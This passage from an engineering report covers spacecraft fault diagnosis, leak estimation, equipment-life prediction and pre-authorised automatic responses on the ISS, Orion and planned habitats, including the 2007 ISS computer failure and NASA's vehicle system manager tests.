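Onboard computers may be too limited to run a full diagnosis at every step, so the software in this study runs one only when the estimated damage moves from one preset level to the next. In an example where a component wore out over 1,000 cycles, the software ran 4 diagnoses in the first 780 cycles and 7 in the last 220, when damage was growing fast.

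### Matching faults to symptoms

To name a fault, software needs to know which symptoms each fault produces. Engineers put this knowledge into a functional fault model, which the software can turn into a table with a row for each fault and a column for each symptom. It then looks for the rows that match the readings. This small example covers a cabin in which sensor A has detected rising carbon dioxide:

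| Fault | Sensor A rising | Sensor B rising | Low air flow through the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn sorbent bed | yes | yes | no |
| Stuck valve | yes | yes | yes |
| Faulty sensor A | yes | no | no |

If both sensors show a rise and nobody has measured the air flow, the worn bed and the stuck valve explain the readings equally well. Engineers call such a set of possible faults an ambiguity group. Adding sensors would make these groups smaller, but every sensor costs money, adds mass and can itself fail.

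### A diagnosis with Bayes' rule

A table of yes and no answers leaves out how common each fault is and how reliably it produces each symptom. Bayes' rule takes both into account:

P(fault | reading) = P(reading | fault) × P(fault) / P(reading)

P(fault) is the fault's probability before the new reading. P(reading | fault) is the probability of getting that reading if the fault is present. Multiplying those two numbers for each possible fault and adding up the results gives P(reading).

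Suppose that sensor A has shown rising carbon dioxide for an hour and that exactly one of the three faults in the table is the cause. Past failures suggest a 50% chance of a worn bed, 20% of a stuck valve and 30% of a faulty sensor. (All the probabilities in this example are illustrative.) Sensor B, which samples the same air, is also rising. It would do so 95% of the time if carbon dioxide really were rising, and 5% of the time if only sensor A were faulty. The products are:

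- worn bed: 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475
- stuck valve: 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.190
- faulty sensor: 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015

The products add up to 0.68, and dividing each one by that total gives the second row of the next table. The third row adds a reading of low air flow, which has a probability of 90% with a stuck valve and 10% with either of the other faults. For the last row, a crew member opens a panel and finds the valve in the wrong position, which has a probability of 98% if the valve is stuck and 2% if it is not.

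| Evidence so far | Worn bed | Stuck valve | Faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A rising | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Sensor B also rising | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| Air flow low | 22% | 78% | under 1% |
| Crew find valve out of position | under 1% | 99% | under 1% |

Sensor B's reading nearly rules out a faulty sensor, but it doesn't help distinguish a bed fault from a valve fault. The odds between those two stay at 5 to 2 because both make the reading equally likely, and ten more carbon dioxide sensors wouldn't change that.

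When two faults produce the same symptoms, the crew or the software needs other evidence to tell them apart. The history may help, since a bed usually wears out over weeks and a valve can stick suddenly. The crew or software can also change something and watch the result, as controllers did in 2013 when they moved the cooling valve through a range of settings. In a carbon dioxide remover with alternating beds, the normal cycle provides such a test. If carbon dioxide rises only while one pair of beds is absorbing it, the fault is probably in that pair or its valves, not in the cabin sensor. Sometimes the crew can act without knowing which fault occurred, because switching to a spare unit solves the problem either way.

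If sensor B had stayed steady, the probability of a faulty sensor would rise to 89%, and the rule that Tang and colleagues propose would take sensor A out of use. But there would still be an 11% chance that the carbon dioxide really was rising and that the software had discarded the only correct warning. If a crew member took a third reading with an equally reliable portable monitor and it was steady too, that chance would fall below 1%.

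These calculations treat the sensors as independent. But if A and B send their data through the same unit, one fault there can make both readings rise. If this happens in half of all sensor faults, the probability of a sensor fault when both readings rise is 19%, not 2%. An engineer who overlooked the shared unit would be too confident that the air was getting worse.

The calculation also assumes a single fault. A system with 100 possible faults has 4,950 possible pairs, and one fault in a pair may hide the other's symptoms. Diagnostic software often tries single faults first for this reason, and the procedures that controllers use on the station have the same limitation.

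### NASA's Deep Space Habitat tests

In 2011 and 2012, NASA tested a complete fault management tool of this kind, the Advanced Caution and Warning System (ACAWS), on the Deep Space Habitat, a ground-based test habitat. *A system for fault management and fault consequences analysis*, by Colombano, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes the tool. An older tool for the station, CRANS, used rules that operators wrote from experience, which proved difficult to keep up to date. ACAWS instead used a model of the vehicle. A model also needs updating when the vehicle changes, but engineers can take the changes from the vehicle's design documents.

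ACAWS detected faults partly with a program that learned only from normal data. The program grouped past combinations of readings into boxes in a space with one dimension for each reading, then measured how far the current readings lay from the nearest box. This could reveal an unusual combination even when each reading was within its limits. A separate program compared pass-or-fail symptoms with a fault table. If several faults matched, it suggested a check for the crew, such as looking at an indicator, and used their answer to shorten the list. It repeated this until one fault remained or it ran out of checks.

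ACAWS also worked out what else a fault had disabled. Colombano and colleagues distinguish failed equipment from "impacted" equipment, which is undamaged but lacks something it needs. A burned-out light bulb has failed, while a bulb that is dark because of a power cut is impacted and will light again when the power returns. The software traced connections from the failed part through the vehicle and listed the equipment that depended on it. After a fault like the 2013 cooling failure, the crew could use this list to see which of the many alarms had a common cause.

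The analysis was useful even before the diagnosis was complete. Suppose one possible fault would disable a fan and a sensor, and the other would disable the same fan and a heater. The crew have lost the fan in either case and can start dealing with that, while listing the sensor and the heater as possible losses. Operators could also enter a hypothetical fault to see its effects, for training or to prepare for the next failure.

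NASA tested ACAWS three times by planting faults in the habitat's power system. In September 2011 the habitat was in the Arizona desert, with flight controllers in Houston working under a simulated communications delay. Three controllers rated ACAWS favourably. In the second test, in June 2012, the team studied how delay affects mission operations and which tools help. One controller said afterwards that there was "little need for us to do anything other than concur". In September 2012, four people lived in the habitat for ten days and used ACAWS to deal with failures of power ports. Some of these failures cut power to carbon dioxide and oxygen sensors, which the crew had to restore within ten minutes under the test rules.

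The results show that crews and controllers could work with the tool, but they are weak evidence of how well it diagnosed faults, because Colombano and colleagues report opinions and comments, not how many diagnoses were right or wrong. They also chose faults that their model covered and that sensors or crew checks could tell apart. A real failure may be missing from the model. It may also cut off the data needed to find it, a difficulty the team noted with power faults.

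They planned to filter out brief spikes in the data, handle several failures at once and account for the phase of flight. They also expected that ACAWS would be easy to connect to the displays then being designed for Orion. Later research extended the work in other directions. For example, Tang and colleagues linked the diagnosis to controls that kept a degraded water system running. In the request described earlier, NASA asked industry for much the same combination of models and crew support, which suggests that the agency does not consider the problem solved.

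### Estimating the size of a leak

Some faults vary in size, and the right response depends on how bad they are. No sensor measures the area of a hole in the hull directly, but software can estimate it from the way the cabin pressure falls. A common method is the Kalman filter, which repeats three steps. It predicts the next reading from its current estimate, compares the prediction with the measurement, and corrects the estimate:

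new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − predicted measurement)

The gain *K* sets the size of the correction. It is small when the sensor is noisy and larger when the prediction is uncertain. To estimate a leak, engineers add the area of the hole to the quantities the filter estimates. If the pressure falls faster than predicted, the filter increases its estimate of the area. An extended Kalman filter handles nonlinear equations by using a straight-line approximation at each step. Tang and colleagues used this method to track clogging in their water filter.

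*Prognostics for Autonomous Deep-Space Habitat Health Management under Multiple Unknown Failure Modes* (Peters, Mohanty and colleagues) summarises a study that applied this method to habitat leaks. *Estimation of Pressure Leakage Severity for Space Habitats Using Extended Kalman Filter* (Mirfarah, Lund and Dyke, 2025) models the falling pressure with a two-stage equation and estimates its parameters with an extended Kalman filter. The same filter gives both the severity of the leak and a forecast of when the pressure will become too low for the crew.

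How quickly such an estimate becomes reliable depends on the size of the hole. In the 100-cubic-metre cabin used earlier, a hole of one square centimetre lowers the pressure by about 1.2 kPa in the first minute, which a good sensor would measure easily. A hole of one square millimetre lowers it by 0.012 kPa in the same time. If the cabin cools by one degree, the pressure falls by 0.34 kPa, as much as the smaller hole would lower it in 28 minutes. Software that ignored temperature would report ordinary cooling as a small leak.

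Temperature matters in large leaks too, because expanding air cools. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) calculates that a habitat with a hole of 100 square centimetres would lose a fifth of its pressure in 2.68 minutes if heat from the surroundings keeps the air at a steady temperature, but in 1.94 minutes if the air cools freely. The paper concludes that detection, isolation and the crew's move to a refuge must all happen on that timescale.

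*Real-time rapid leakage estimation for deep space habitats using exponentially-weighted adaptively-refined search* (2022) tested a different method on real readings from a small pressure chamber. Its algorithm searches for the hole size that best fits the pressure readings, giving recent ones more weight so that it can follow a growing leak. It accurately tracked both constant and changing leaks in the chamber. A working habitat would add disturbances such as heaters, crew activity and gas from the supply tanks.

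Pressure readings do little to locate a hole, because pressure evens out quickly through connected modules. The crew can close the hatches and see which module keeps losing air. *International space station leak localization using attitude response data* proposes using the station's motion. Escaping air pushes on the station like a small thruster, and a filter estimates the resulting torque after allowing for drag and gravity. The torque narrows down the location but may not pinpoint it, because a hole anywhere along the same line of thrust would turn the station the same way.

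### Too few failures to learn from

Machine learning works best with many labelled examples, but there are very few of serious spacecraft faults. The 33 urgent faults that Valinia and colleagues counted on the station over about 17 years were spread across many kinds of equipment. Recorded faults may also lack a diagnosis. Peters and colleagues cite a NASA review of the station's problem reports in which many electrical faults had "unknown" as their root cause. Engineers also redesign equipment after serious failures, so old examples may not apply to the new design.

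Many methods, including the detection program in ACAWS, learn only from normal data, which is plentiful. They can find readings that differ from the past, but a difference is not necessarily a fault, since a new exercise schedule also changes the carbon dioxide readings. *Unraveling Anomalies in Time* (2024) groups unusual stretches of data from life support that uses plants to recycle air and water. Engineers have no clear definition of an unhealthy state for this kind of system, but people can try to interpret the groups. An earlier comparison of six detection methods by the same team favoured two older methods over deep learning (neural networks with many layers). The two older methods tended to find different kinds of anomaly. According to Moddemann, Steude and colleagues, engineers still monitor the station's life support data and diagnose failures through laborious manual processes.

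Learning from normal data can also help find bad sensors. In *Sensor Fault Detection in Smart Extraterrestrial Habitats Using Unsupervised Learning*, Wang, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, on healthy readings. These networks reconstruct healthy readings well and faulty ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests a fault. The team tested this on temperature and pressure sensors in HabSim, a computer simulation of a habitat. Wang also tested sensor-fault detection during simulated fires and meteorite impacts, when working sensors also give abnormal readings, and used a second network to fill in data missing from faulty sensors. The filled-in values can keep other software running, but a Bayes calculation should not count them as new evidence, because the network derives them from data the software already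 has.

Learned methods often do poorly in conditions that their training data did not include. In *Bayesian thermal digital twin for a space habitat*, Manikkan, Rhee and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to use physical models, and they build one of heat flow in a test habitat. The laws of heat and gas flow still hold during a failure that has never happened before, so a physical model can predict the effects of a new kind of hole or blockage if its equations include the parts involved.

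Physical models can also generate the missing examples. The simulated valve leak mentioned earlier came from a computer model of STEVE, a test rig at the University of Colorado Boulder that is a simplified version of the station's carbon dioxide remover. The simulation covered four cycles, each with 80 minutes of taking up carbon dioxide and 80 minutes of releasing it, and the leak began at a random time in the third. *A Diagnostics Model for Detecting Leak Severity* estimates how bad a leak in such a system is, rather than only detecting it. Researchers can repeat a simulated fault thousands of times, but they can only simulate faults they have thought of, and errors in the simulation carry over to any model trained on its data.

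For UC Davis' *Modeling Spacecraft ECLSS Systems and System Anomalies*, students built a working carbon dioxide remover called ZeoDe and let in humid air to degrade its absorbent bed. According to the page, a leak could wear out a bed this way unnoticed while a habitat is empty. The diagnosis would have to identify the leak as well as the worn bed, because a replacement bed would also wear out if the crew left the leak unrepaired.

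Generative models offer another source of examples. They learn the patterns in a set of data and produce new data with similar patterns. *A generative machine learning framework for anomaly response in cyclical processes* (Ibrahim, Eshima and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to life support processes that repeat. Carbon dioxide removal suits the approach because every cycle adds an example of how the equipment behaves. A generative model can supply variations on the faults in its data, but it has no sound basis for producing a failure unlike any of them.

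### Predicting how long equipment will last

Prognosis usually means estimating remaining useful life, the time until the equipment fails. A physical model can do this when engineers understand how the failure develops, as with a leak. For equipment that wears out in less familiar ways, Peters and colleagues learn from histories of similar equipment that run from the start of decline to failure. They assume that nobody recorded which failure mode ended each history.

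Their software first condenses each sensor's curve into a few numbers and roughly groups the histories. For each group, it fits a formula that relates those numbers to the logarithm of the time to failure. It then recalculates the probability that each history belongs to each group, and repeats both steps until the results settle. A penalty pushes the influence of uninformative sensors towards zero. To assess a working unit, the software compares its readings with the stored histories, picks the most common failure mode among the closest matches, and predicts the remaining life from histories with that mode.

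The team tested this on 400 simulated histories, 200 for each of two failure modes, with 20 sensors. For each mode, only four sensors were strongly informative. The table shows how many of the 320 training histories the software assigned to the right mode.

| Signal-to-noise ratio of the informative sensors | Mode 1 correct | Mode 2 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 55% | 91% |
| 5 to 8 | 89% | 83% |
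| 8 to 11 | 84% | 84% |

The software put nearly half of the mode 1 histories in the wrong group when the data were noisiest. It was less successful at discarding sensors, keeping all 20 at the two higher noise levels and dropping only one for each mode at the lowest.

Lifetime predictions generally improved until about halfway through a unit's life and then levelled off. The error measure makes late predictions look better than they are, because it expresses the error as a percentage of the unit's whole life. For a pump that lasts 1,000 hours and has run for 900, a 10% error is 100 hours, which is all the time the pump has left.

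The second test used NASA's simulated data on jet engines, with 100 engines for training and 100 for testing. Peters and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones that were given the correct failure modes for some or all of the training data. Their method had no failure-mode labels, yet it was more accurate than both for engines with up to 60, 80 or 100 cycles left. It was less accurate than both for engines with up to 40 cycles left, and fell between them for those with up to 20. The early predictions would help a crew plan spare parts, but the later ones matter more when the crew must decide whether to shut a machine down that day.

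The method also requires the number of failure modes to be known in advance, and it assumes that only one of them affects each unit. Peters and colleagues suggest collecting the histories during an initial period of the habitat's operation. But a habitat with a few carbon dioxide beds cannot produce hundreds of failures in its first months, so most of the histories would have to come from test equipment on Earth.

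## What the system may do without asking

Diagnosis can end with several possible faults, some of which will do damage before anyone has identified the actual one. For those cases, designers approve a response before launch. In 2013, for example, the station's software shut down a cooling loop before anyone knew why it was too cold.

### The parts of a pre-authorised mitigation

"Isolate a leaking coolant loop" is too vague an instruction to give to software, because it doesn't specify what counts as a leak, what to do with the equipment the loop was cooling, or who may turn the loop back on. A usable approval must specify seven things.

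The table below gives an example for an imaginary ship with two coolant loops, A and B. The ship's equipment gives off 10 kW of heat, and either loop alone can carry 7 kW. The ship also has two carbon dioxide removers, one cooled by each loop, and one remover is enough for the crew. The level in each loop's expansion tank shows how much coolant is left. The figures are illustrative.

| Part | What designers settle in advance | Example: Loop A is leaking |
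|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The readings that start the response | Loop A's tank level has dropped 5% in ten minutes, and its pump pressure is falling too |
| Conditions | What else must be true at that moment | Loop B and remover 2 are working normally, and the ship is not docking or firing its engine |
| Action | The commands, in order | Switch off remover 1 and the science equipment (3 kW in all), move Loop A's other loads to Loop B, stop pump A, close Loop A's valves |
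| Safe end state | How the ship should be afterwards | Loop B carries 7 kW within its temperature limits, remover 2 is running, and Loop A is shut |
| Time limit | How long the action may take, and how long the end state stays safe | Two minutes to finish; 12 hours before the coolant left in Loop A may freeze |
| Way back | Who may undo the action, and how | The crew or the ground restart Loop A after checking the tank; the software never restarts it alone |
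| Report | What the crew and the ground receive | An alarm, the reason for it, a list of what is off and what now has no backup, and the 12-hour deadline |

The software sheds loads before it stops the pump because equipment on a stopped loop starts to overheat. If Loop B is already faulty, or a valve has not closed after two minutes, the approval no longer applies and the crew decides what to do.

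The trigger uses two readings to guard against a bad sensor. *Enhancing Future Commercial Space Stations* (Chen, Walker and Williams, 2025) reports that biased sensors or misrouted data have set off the space station's ammonia response several times when nothing was leaking. On the imaginary ship, a false alarm would interrupt the science and leave the crew with one loop and one remover for a few hours. That is tolerable as long as nothing else fails, so the report has to list what no longer has a backup.

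### Which actions qualify

An action is suitable for advance approval if it is reversible, works quickly, does little harm when the diagnosis is wrong, and does not disable anything else that matters. Closing a vent to space nearly meets all of these requirements. It stops the leak if the vent was the cause and does almost no harm if it was not. According to Chen and colleagues, the station's limit for closing every such path is 30 seconds from the alarm.

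Other actions are harder to undo than they look. A sudden shutdown can damage an oxygen generator, so Chen and colleagues advise designers to consider how often false alarms will trigger a shutdown. Switching a specimen freezer back on doesn't save specimens that have already thawed. In *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions*, Tobias and McMillan (2023) describe a procedure for NASA's Orion capsule that clears smoke by venting all the cabin air to space and then refilling the cabin. This would kill anyone without a sealed suit, so the procedure is a poor candidate for software to carry out without asking.

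Most pre-authorised actions belong to one of these types:

| Action | What it achieves | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safing | Stops a faulty subsystem from damaging itself or others | The ship loses a function it needs at that moment |
| Switching to a spare | Keeps the function going | Whatever broke the first unit, such as a short circuit or dirty coolant, breaks the spare too |
| Load shedding | Saves power or cooling by switching off healthy but less important equipment | The order of importance is wrong for the situation |
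| Closing a valve | Stops gas or liquid from spreading or escaping | Equipment further along the pipe loses its supply |
| Closing a hatch | Seals off a whole module | Someone is on the wrong side |

Station crews never close a hatch between themselves and the vehicle that would take them home. Tobias and McMillan give two reasons: the mechanism may jam, and during a leak the pressure difference can hold the hatch shut. According to Chen and colleagues, leak-search procedures allow no more than 50 pounds of force (222 newtons) to reopen a hatch. A pressure difference of only 1.7 mmHg produces that much force on a hatch of one square metre. In the 100-cubic-metre cabin from the earlier calculations, a hole of one square centimetre would create that difference 11 seconds after someone closed the hatch.

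The station's automatic responses close valves but leave the hatches to the crew, because closing a hatch automatically could trap someone. Automatic hatch closure may be suitable while a ship is dormant and empty, but not once the crew return.

### Two safe actions that do harm together

On the imaginary ship, remover 1 draws power from main line 1 and remover 2 from main line 2. The designers have approved a second response, which disconnects line 2 if it develops a short circuit. This turns off remover 2, which they accepted because remover 1 is enough for the crew.

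Suppose Loop A leaks, and the software switches off remover 1. An hour later line 2 shorts, and the software disconnects it. The software has taken only actions its designers approved, but nothing is now removing carbon dioxide. By the earlier calculation, four people could begin to feel ill within hours in a large cabin, and in under an hour in one the size of Orion's. If the second alarm reports only a power fault, the crew may not realise that it affects the air until a carbon dioxide alarm sounds.

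Requiring remover 1 to be running before the second response can start would catch the problem. But leaving a shorted line connected could start a fire, so the software also needs an alternative. It could disconnect line 2 and then restart remover 1 on Loop B, which has spare capacity now that remover 2 is off.

Even that fails if both faults occur at the same instant, because each response finds the other remover running and switches off its own. Programmers call this a race condition. Designers can prevent it by having a single program grant permission for such actions one at a time. They can't find all these conflicts by hand, because 50 approved responses make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, even before counting the different orders in which they could happen.

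### What the space station does automatically

The space station responds automatically to loss of pressure, fire and an ammonia leak into its cooling water. *Integration of Automated Safing Responses* (2004) says these automatic responses are meant to support the crew's own response. They limit the damage and prepare the station for people to work on the problem.

A rapid loss of pressure triggers the response when the pressure is falling faster than a set rate and has already dropped by a set amount. Chen and colleagues define "rapid" as 0.87 mmHg a minute or more. A hole of about 0.86 square centimetres would cause that rate of loss, according to the choked-flow formula and the 899 cubic metres of air that the station held in 2011.

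The software then closes the valves that lead overboard, turns off the fans, stops the supply of gas from tanks and generators, and powers down equipment that low pressure could damage. With the fans off, the crew may be able to hear the leak, and they can hold a light panel across a hatchway to see which way the air pushes it. Stopping the gas supply lets them measure the true leak rate, which they need to calculate their reserve time. This is the number of minutes until the pressure reaches 490 mmHg (65 kPa), when some key equipment stops working:

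T = P × ln(490/P) / (dP/dt)

Here *P* is the current pressure in mmHg and d*P*/d*t* is its rate of change per minute, a negative number. A hole of one square centimetre in the 2011 station would lower the pressure by 1.01 mmHg a minute at first, so the crew would have

T = 760 × (−0.439) / (−1.01) ≈ 330 minutes

That is five and a half hours, compared with the 37 minutes the same hole would give a crew in the 100-cubic-metre cabin. As the crew close off healthy modules to find the leaking one, less air feeds the leak and the reserve time shrinks. When it reaches ten minutes, they stop searching and retreat behind a hatch they know will hold. Onboard computers calculate the reserve time, but Tobias and McMillan explain that crews also learn to work it out with a pressure gauge and a watch, since an emergency may cut them off from the computers.

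The fire response in the American segment starts after a smoke detector's reading crosses its threshold three times in a row. The software stops the ventilation, closes the valves between modules and shuts off the oxygen supply. If the detector is inside an equipment rack, the software also cuts power to that rack. In weightlessness, a fire in still air soon uses up the oxygen around it, although a burning lithium-ion battery releases its own oxygen. The equipment stays off until the crew or ground controllers turn it back on.

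A crew member who sees or smells smoke can start the response by hand. Chen and colleagues note that the fans inside the module then keep running, because moving air carries smoke to the detectors and helps to locate the source. The designers specified different actions for a detector's reading because it is different evidence from a person's report.

Chen and colleagues count at least 20 activations of the automatic fire response in six years, all of them false alarms, often caused by dust. The station has had some smoke but never a fire. Each activation stops the air from circulating, so exhaled carbon dioxide can collect around people, which limits how long the response can last even when nothing is burning. To avoid false alarms, the station now disables smoke detectors during dusty work such as the weekly cleaning, and the crew have to notice any smoke themselves. A later section compares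 the harm from false alarms with the harm from failing to respond to a real fire.

NASA has also seen its automated responses interfere with each other. Before one spacewalk, the airlock was sealed off at a lower pressure than the rest of the station when a false depressurisation alarm sounded. The software let air into the airlock so that the crew could get out. The rush of air stirred up dust, which set off the smoke detectors and caused a false fire alarm. Engineers changed the software to ignore the smoke detectors during a depressurisation response. That stopped the false alarms, but a meteoroid strike could cause both a leak and a fire, and the crew would then have to detect the fire without the alarm.

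The original software also had a conflict within a single response. It switched off the units that control cabin pressure, in case they were venting air overboard, but those units contained the station's most accurate pressure sensors. The crew therefore lost their best measurement of the leak when they needed it. The software now turns the units off and on again.

The right response to a leak depends on the vehicle. When the cabin leaks, Orion's software closes the overboard valves and adds oxygen as the pressure falls, whereas the station stops adding gas. Tobias and McMillan explain that a crew in Orion cannot retreat to another module, and that a pressure drop that would take six and a half hours on the station would take less than ten minutes in Orion. The software then holds the cabin at 8 pounds per square inch (55 kPa) for up to an hour so that the crew, instead of looking for the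 hole, can put on their spacesuits, which can support them for up to six days.

Air used to maintain pressure during a leak cannot be recovered. Holding 55 kPa for an hour with a hole of one square centimetre would use about 47 kg of air. Responding to a false alarm is fairly safe and would waste far less, because the software only has to replace gas that escapes. The loss during a real leak is acceptable because the crew would otherwise lose consciousness before they had their suits on.

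### The computer failure of June 2007

On 13 June 2007, all three redundant channels of the main computers in the station's Russian segment lost power. The computers helped control the station's orientation and, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Troubles of an old space station*, ran equipment for supplying oxygen and removing carbon dioxide. The space shuttle Atlantis was docked and could help hold the station steady with its thrusters. Route Fifty's *NASA helps review space station failure* (2007) reports that NASA said air and water were in no immediate danger.

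Investigators first suspected a new piece of the station's American power system, but they were misled by a coincidence in timing. Spaceflight's *Legacy of ISS Computer Crisis* (2008) quotes a NASA official who explained that the crew had attached it about a minute before the failure, and that both sides had technical reasons to expect an electrical effect.

IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007), which draws on internal NASA reports, traces the outage to a power monitor meant to protect the computers. The monitor was upstream of them and could turn them off if it detected a surge too large for the normal filters. Its "power off" command ran to all three channels. Water had condensed on the monitor's connectors, probably because a nearby dehumidifier was malfunctioning, and had corroded the pins. One command line short-circuited, and the computers received a command to turn off although there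 had been no surge.

The protective equipment directly caused the outage, and condensation was the underlying cause. The equipment also lacked most of what a sound pre-authorised mitigation needs. A single wire could trigger it, and no second measurement had to confirm the surge. Its end state was unsafe because the station needed the computers. The outage also could not be reversed while the short lasted, because the false command persisted.

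The shared command also defeated the purpose of having three channels. If each channel has a 1% chance of failing in a given month and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same month is one in a million. A shared line with a 0.1% chance of shorting raises that chance to about one in a thousand.

The crew restored two of the three computers by bypassing the monitor with jumper cables, and the system was working by the time Atlantis left on 19 June. The bypass left the computers exposed to real surges, but controllers accepted this risk because the power supply had become steady. The crew's electronic probes failed to locate the fault, and they found the corrosion weeks later by taking the equipment apart.

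According to IEEE Spectrum, the same failure on the way to Mars would probably have been fatal. The evidence is mixed. A Mars crew would have had no shuttle to keep their spacecraft steady and no supply ship bringing new computers. But the repair that worked used cables already on board, and the crew completed it within days. The hard part was knowing where to connect the cables. Fyodor Yurchikhin, the station's commander, described the crew as the last link in a long chain of people working on the problem. He also said they had gone three days without sleep, and that the mission would have had to end if the computers had stayed off.

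### Layers of control and adjustable autonomy

A vehicle system manager coordinates the responses of all the subsystems but does not replace local protection. A circuit breaker has to open within milliseconds of a short, before any program could work out the consequences for the rest of the ship. Local controllers therefore act first on their own equipment and report what they have done. The manager then works out what the ship has lost and makes a new plan. It also tells the local controllers in advance what order to follow when they must switch something off at once.

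Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center used layered control of this kind on life support equipment in 1997. Four people spent 91 days in a sealed chamber, while wheat in a second chamber turned some of their carbon dioxide into oxygen. An incinerator burned solid waste, using oxygen and producing more carbon dioxide for the plants. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, by Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, describes the software, called 3T, that moved gases between the chambers and the incinerator. Its lowest layer operated the hardware, the middle layer chose and ordered the steps, and the top layer planned how to share the oxygen between the crew and the incinerator.

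Dorais and colleagues use "adjustable autonomy" to describe a system whose level of autonomy can change while it runs. A person could take over any layer of 3T and leave the others automatic. For example, an engineer could turn off automatic control of oxygen alone, redirect the flow by hand, and later return control to the software. Manual commands still went through the software, which did not overwrite them while manual control was active. The software also adjusted when someone removed a sensor for calibration, and it prompted the engineers for laboratory results that no sensor could supply.

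3T ran around the clock for 73 days. In earlier tests, engineers had spent at least 16 hours a day at the life support controls. With 3T, gas transfer took them 6 to 8 hours a week, plus 6 hours for each incineration (every four days) and 3 hours for each harvest (every 16 to 20 days). If these hours are additive, as they appear to be, the total was roughly 18 to 20 hours a week, compared with at least 112 before. This comparison overstates the saving, because the older figure covers life support as a whole and the newer one covers only gas transfer. Dorais and colleagues also do not report how well the software handled faults.

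### The 2018 habitat demonstration

About twenty years later, NASA ran a multi-day test of a vehicle system manager at Johnson Space Center, on a simulated habitat with nobody aboard. The test, which Aaseng, Frank and colleagues describe in *Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System*, used real flight computers, network switches and power distribution hardware. Recorded data replaced two life support machines, and the remaining loads were simulated.

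A separate power controller protected the electrical system. Every five minutes it sent the manager a forecast of the power and energy available over the next two hours. The manager sent back a schedule showing which of 13 loads should be on in each five-minute period, and which to switch off first if something failed. The schedule had to follow several rules. Two life support machines had to be both on or both off, because one produced methane, the other processed it, and the habitat could not store it. An experiment rack with a freezer could stay off for no more than 30 minutes.

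The team ran eight scenarios, two of them without faults. In three others, they disabled one flight computer, cut power to two of the three computers, or corrupted the messages between the computers. The last three covered a fault in the methane processor, the loss of a battery, and the battery's return. To create the faults, the team disconnected computers, replayed recordings of failed equipment, and sent "silent" commands that moved a switch without the usual notification, so the software had to detect the change on its own.

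When the methane processor failed, the manager also shut down the machine that supplied it and kept both off in the new schedule. The battery fault was harder to handle. Five minutes into a 55-minute eclipse, when the habitat had no solar power, a switch failed and cut off one of its two batteries. The loads are listed here in the order the controller would shed them.

| Load | Power (kW) |
|---|---|
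| Atmosphere monitor | 0.40 |
| Cabin air fan | 0.40 |
| Oxygen generator fan | 0.30 |
| Experiment rack with freezer | 0.20 |
| Methane processor | 0.10 |
| Drinking water dispenser | 0.02 |
| Carbon dioxide reactor (the source of the methane) | 0.10 |
| Network switches and flight computers | 0.89 |

The power controller shed the first three loads at once, which left 1.31 kW of load. Over a full eclipse, the loads still running would use 1.20 kWh, but the remaining battery could supply only 1.13 kWh within its limits. The next load on the list was the experiment rack, and the freezer rule prevented the software from leaving it off for the rest of the eclipse. The manager found that switching the rack off for 30 minutes would save 0.10 kWh and reduce the total to 1.10 kWh, a margin of about 3%.

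The main result is this division of labour between the power controller and the manager. The power controller could protect the battery quickly using a simple list, but the list didn't include the rules about freezers or methane. The manager took longer and applied those rules.

This order of load shedding would be dangerous with people aboard, because the cabin air fan and the oxygen generator fan are among the first loads shut off. It would impair air monitoring even in an empty habitat, because air sensors need moving air and the atmosphere monitor is also switched off. Aaseng and colleagues chose the power figures to make the scenarios interesting, not to represent real equipment, so the list is not a proposal for a flight. It does show that a habitat needs different priorities when crew are aboard, and that changing the list has to be part of their return.

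The team allowed each battery to discharge by only 30%. Running all 13 loads through the whole eclipse would have taken about 2.2 kWh, less than 60% of the 3.78 kWh in a full battery, so one battery could have kept everything on if the software had been allowed to drain it that far. Limits like this usually exist to make batteries last longer. With a crew aboard, wearing the battery a little would probably be better than stopping the air circulation, and designers can write that exception into the approval before flight.

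Aaseng and colleagues report that every application worked in the tests. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Frank writes that the manager could detect and respond to 159 faults, but the eight scenarios tested only a handful of them, and Aaseng and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage was incomplete. The planner and some other parts ran on desktop computers instead of flight hardware, and every load was either on or off, whereas real fans and heaters have several settings. The team also did not test what happens when equipment uses more energy than the forecast allows, which could easily use up a 3% margin. Frank reports that the team later expanded the system to 24 loads and about 50 operating rules.

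### Gateway's planned manager

NASA intended to use a vehicle system manager on Gateway, a small space station that would orbit the Moon and be empty for most of each year. Frank writes that the requirement was up to 21 days of operation without ground contact when no crew were aboard. That matches the two to three weeks that Badger's study set for a dormant ship at Mars.

*Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* (2023) places Gateway's Vehicle System Manager at the top of a hierarchy of control systems spanning the station's modules and visiting vehicles. The manager would run the mission timeline, allocate resources, manage faults and control the vehicle as a whole. *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management* describes a prototype that its developers tested on an engine firing that could fail at different times and for different reasons.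 The prototype detected the faults, identified which capabilities the station had lost, and made a new plan.

The designers planned to use assume-guarantee contracts to keep the layers from working against each other. *Modular Autonomous Systems Technology Framework*, by Badger, Claunch and Mathis, includes these contracts in an earlier framework for linking subsystems to a central manager. A contract specifies what a component needs and what it will deliver if those needs are met. A carbon dioxide remover's contract might guarantee a level below 3 mmHg, assuming the remover has 1 kW of power and a working coolant loop. Before approving a power cut, the manager could check whether it would violate another component's assumptions. On the imaginary ship, this check would show that disconnecting line 2 would leave the crew without a working remover.

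The contracts are only as reliable as the assumptions engineers write into them. The designers of the Russian computers would have had to list "no false command from the power monitor" as an assumption, but they had not anticipated that failure. Badger (2023), in *Formal Guarantees for Autonomous Operation of Human Spacecraft*, describes the mathematical analysis of Gateway's contracts as planned work.

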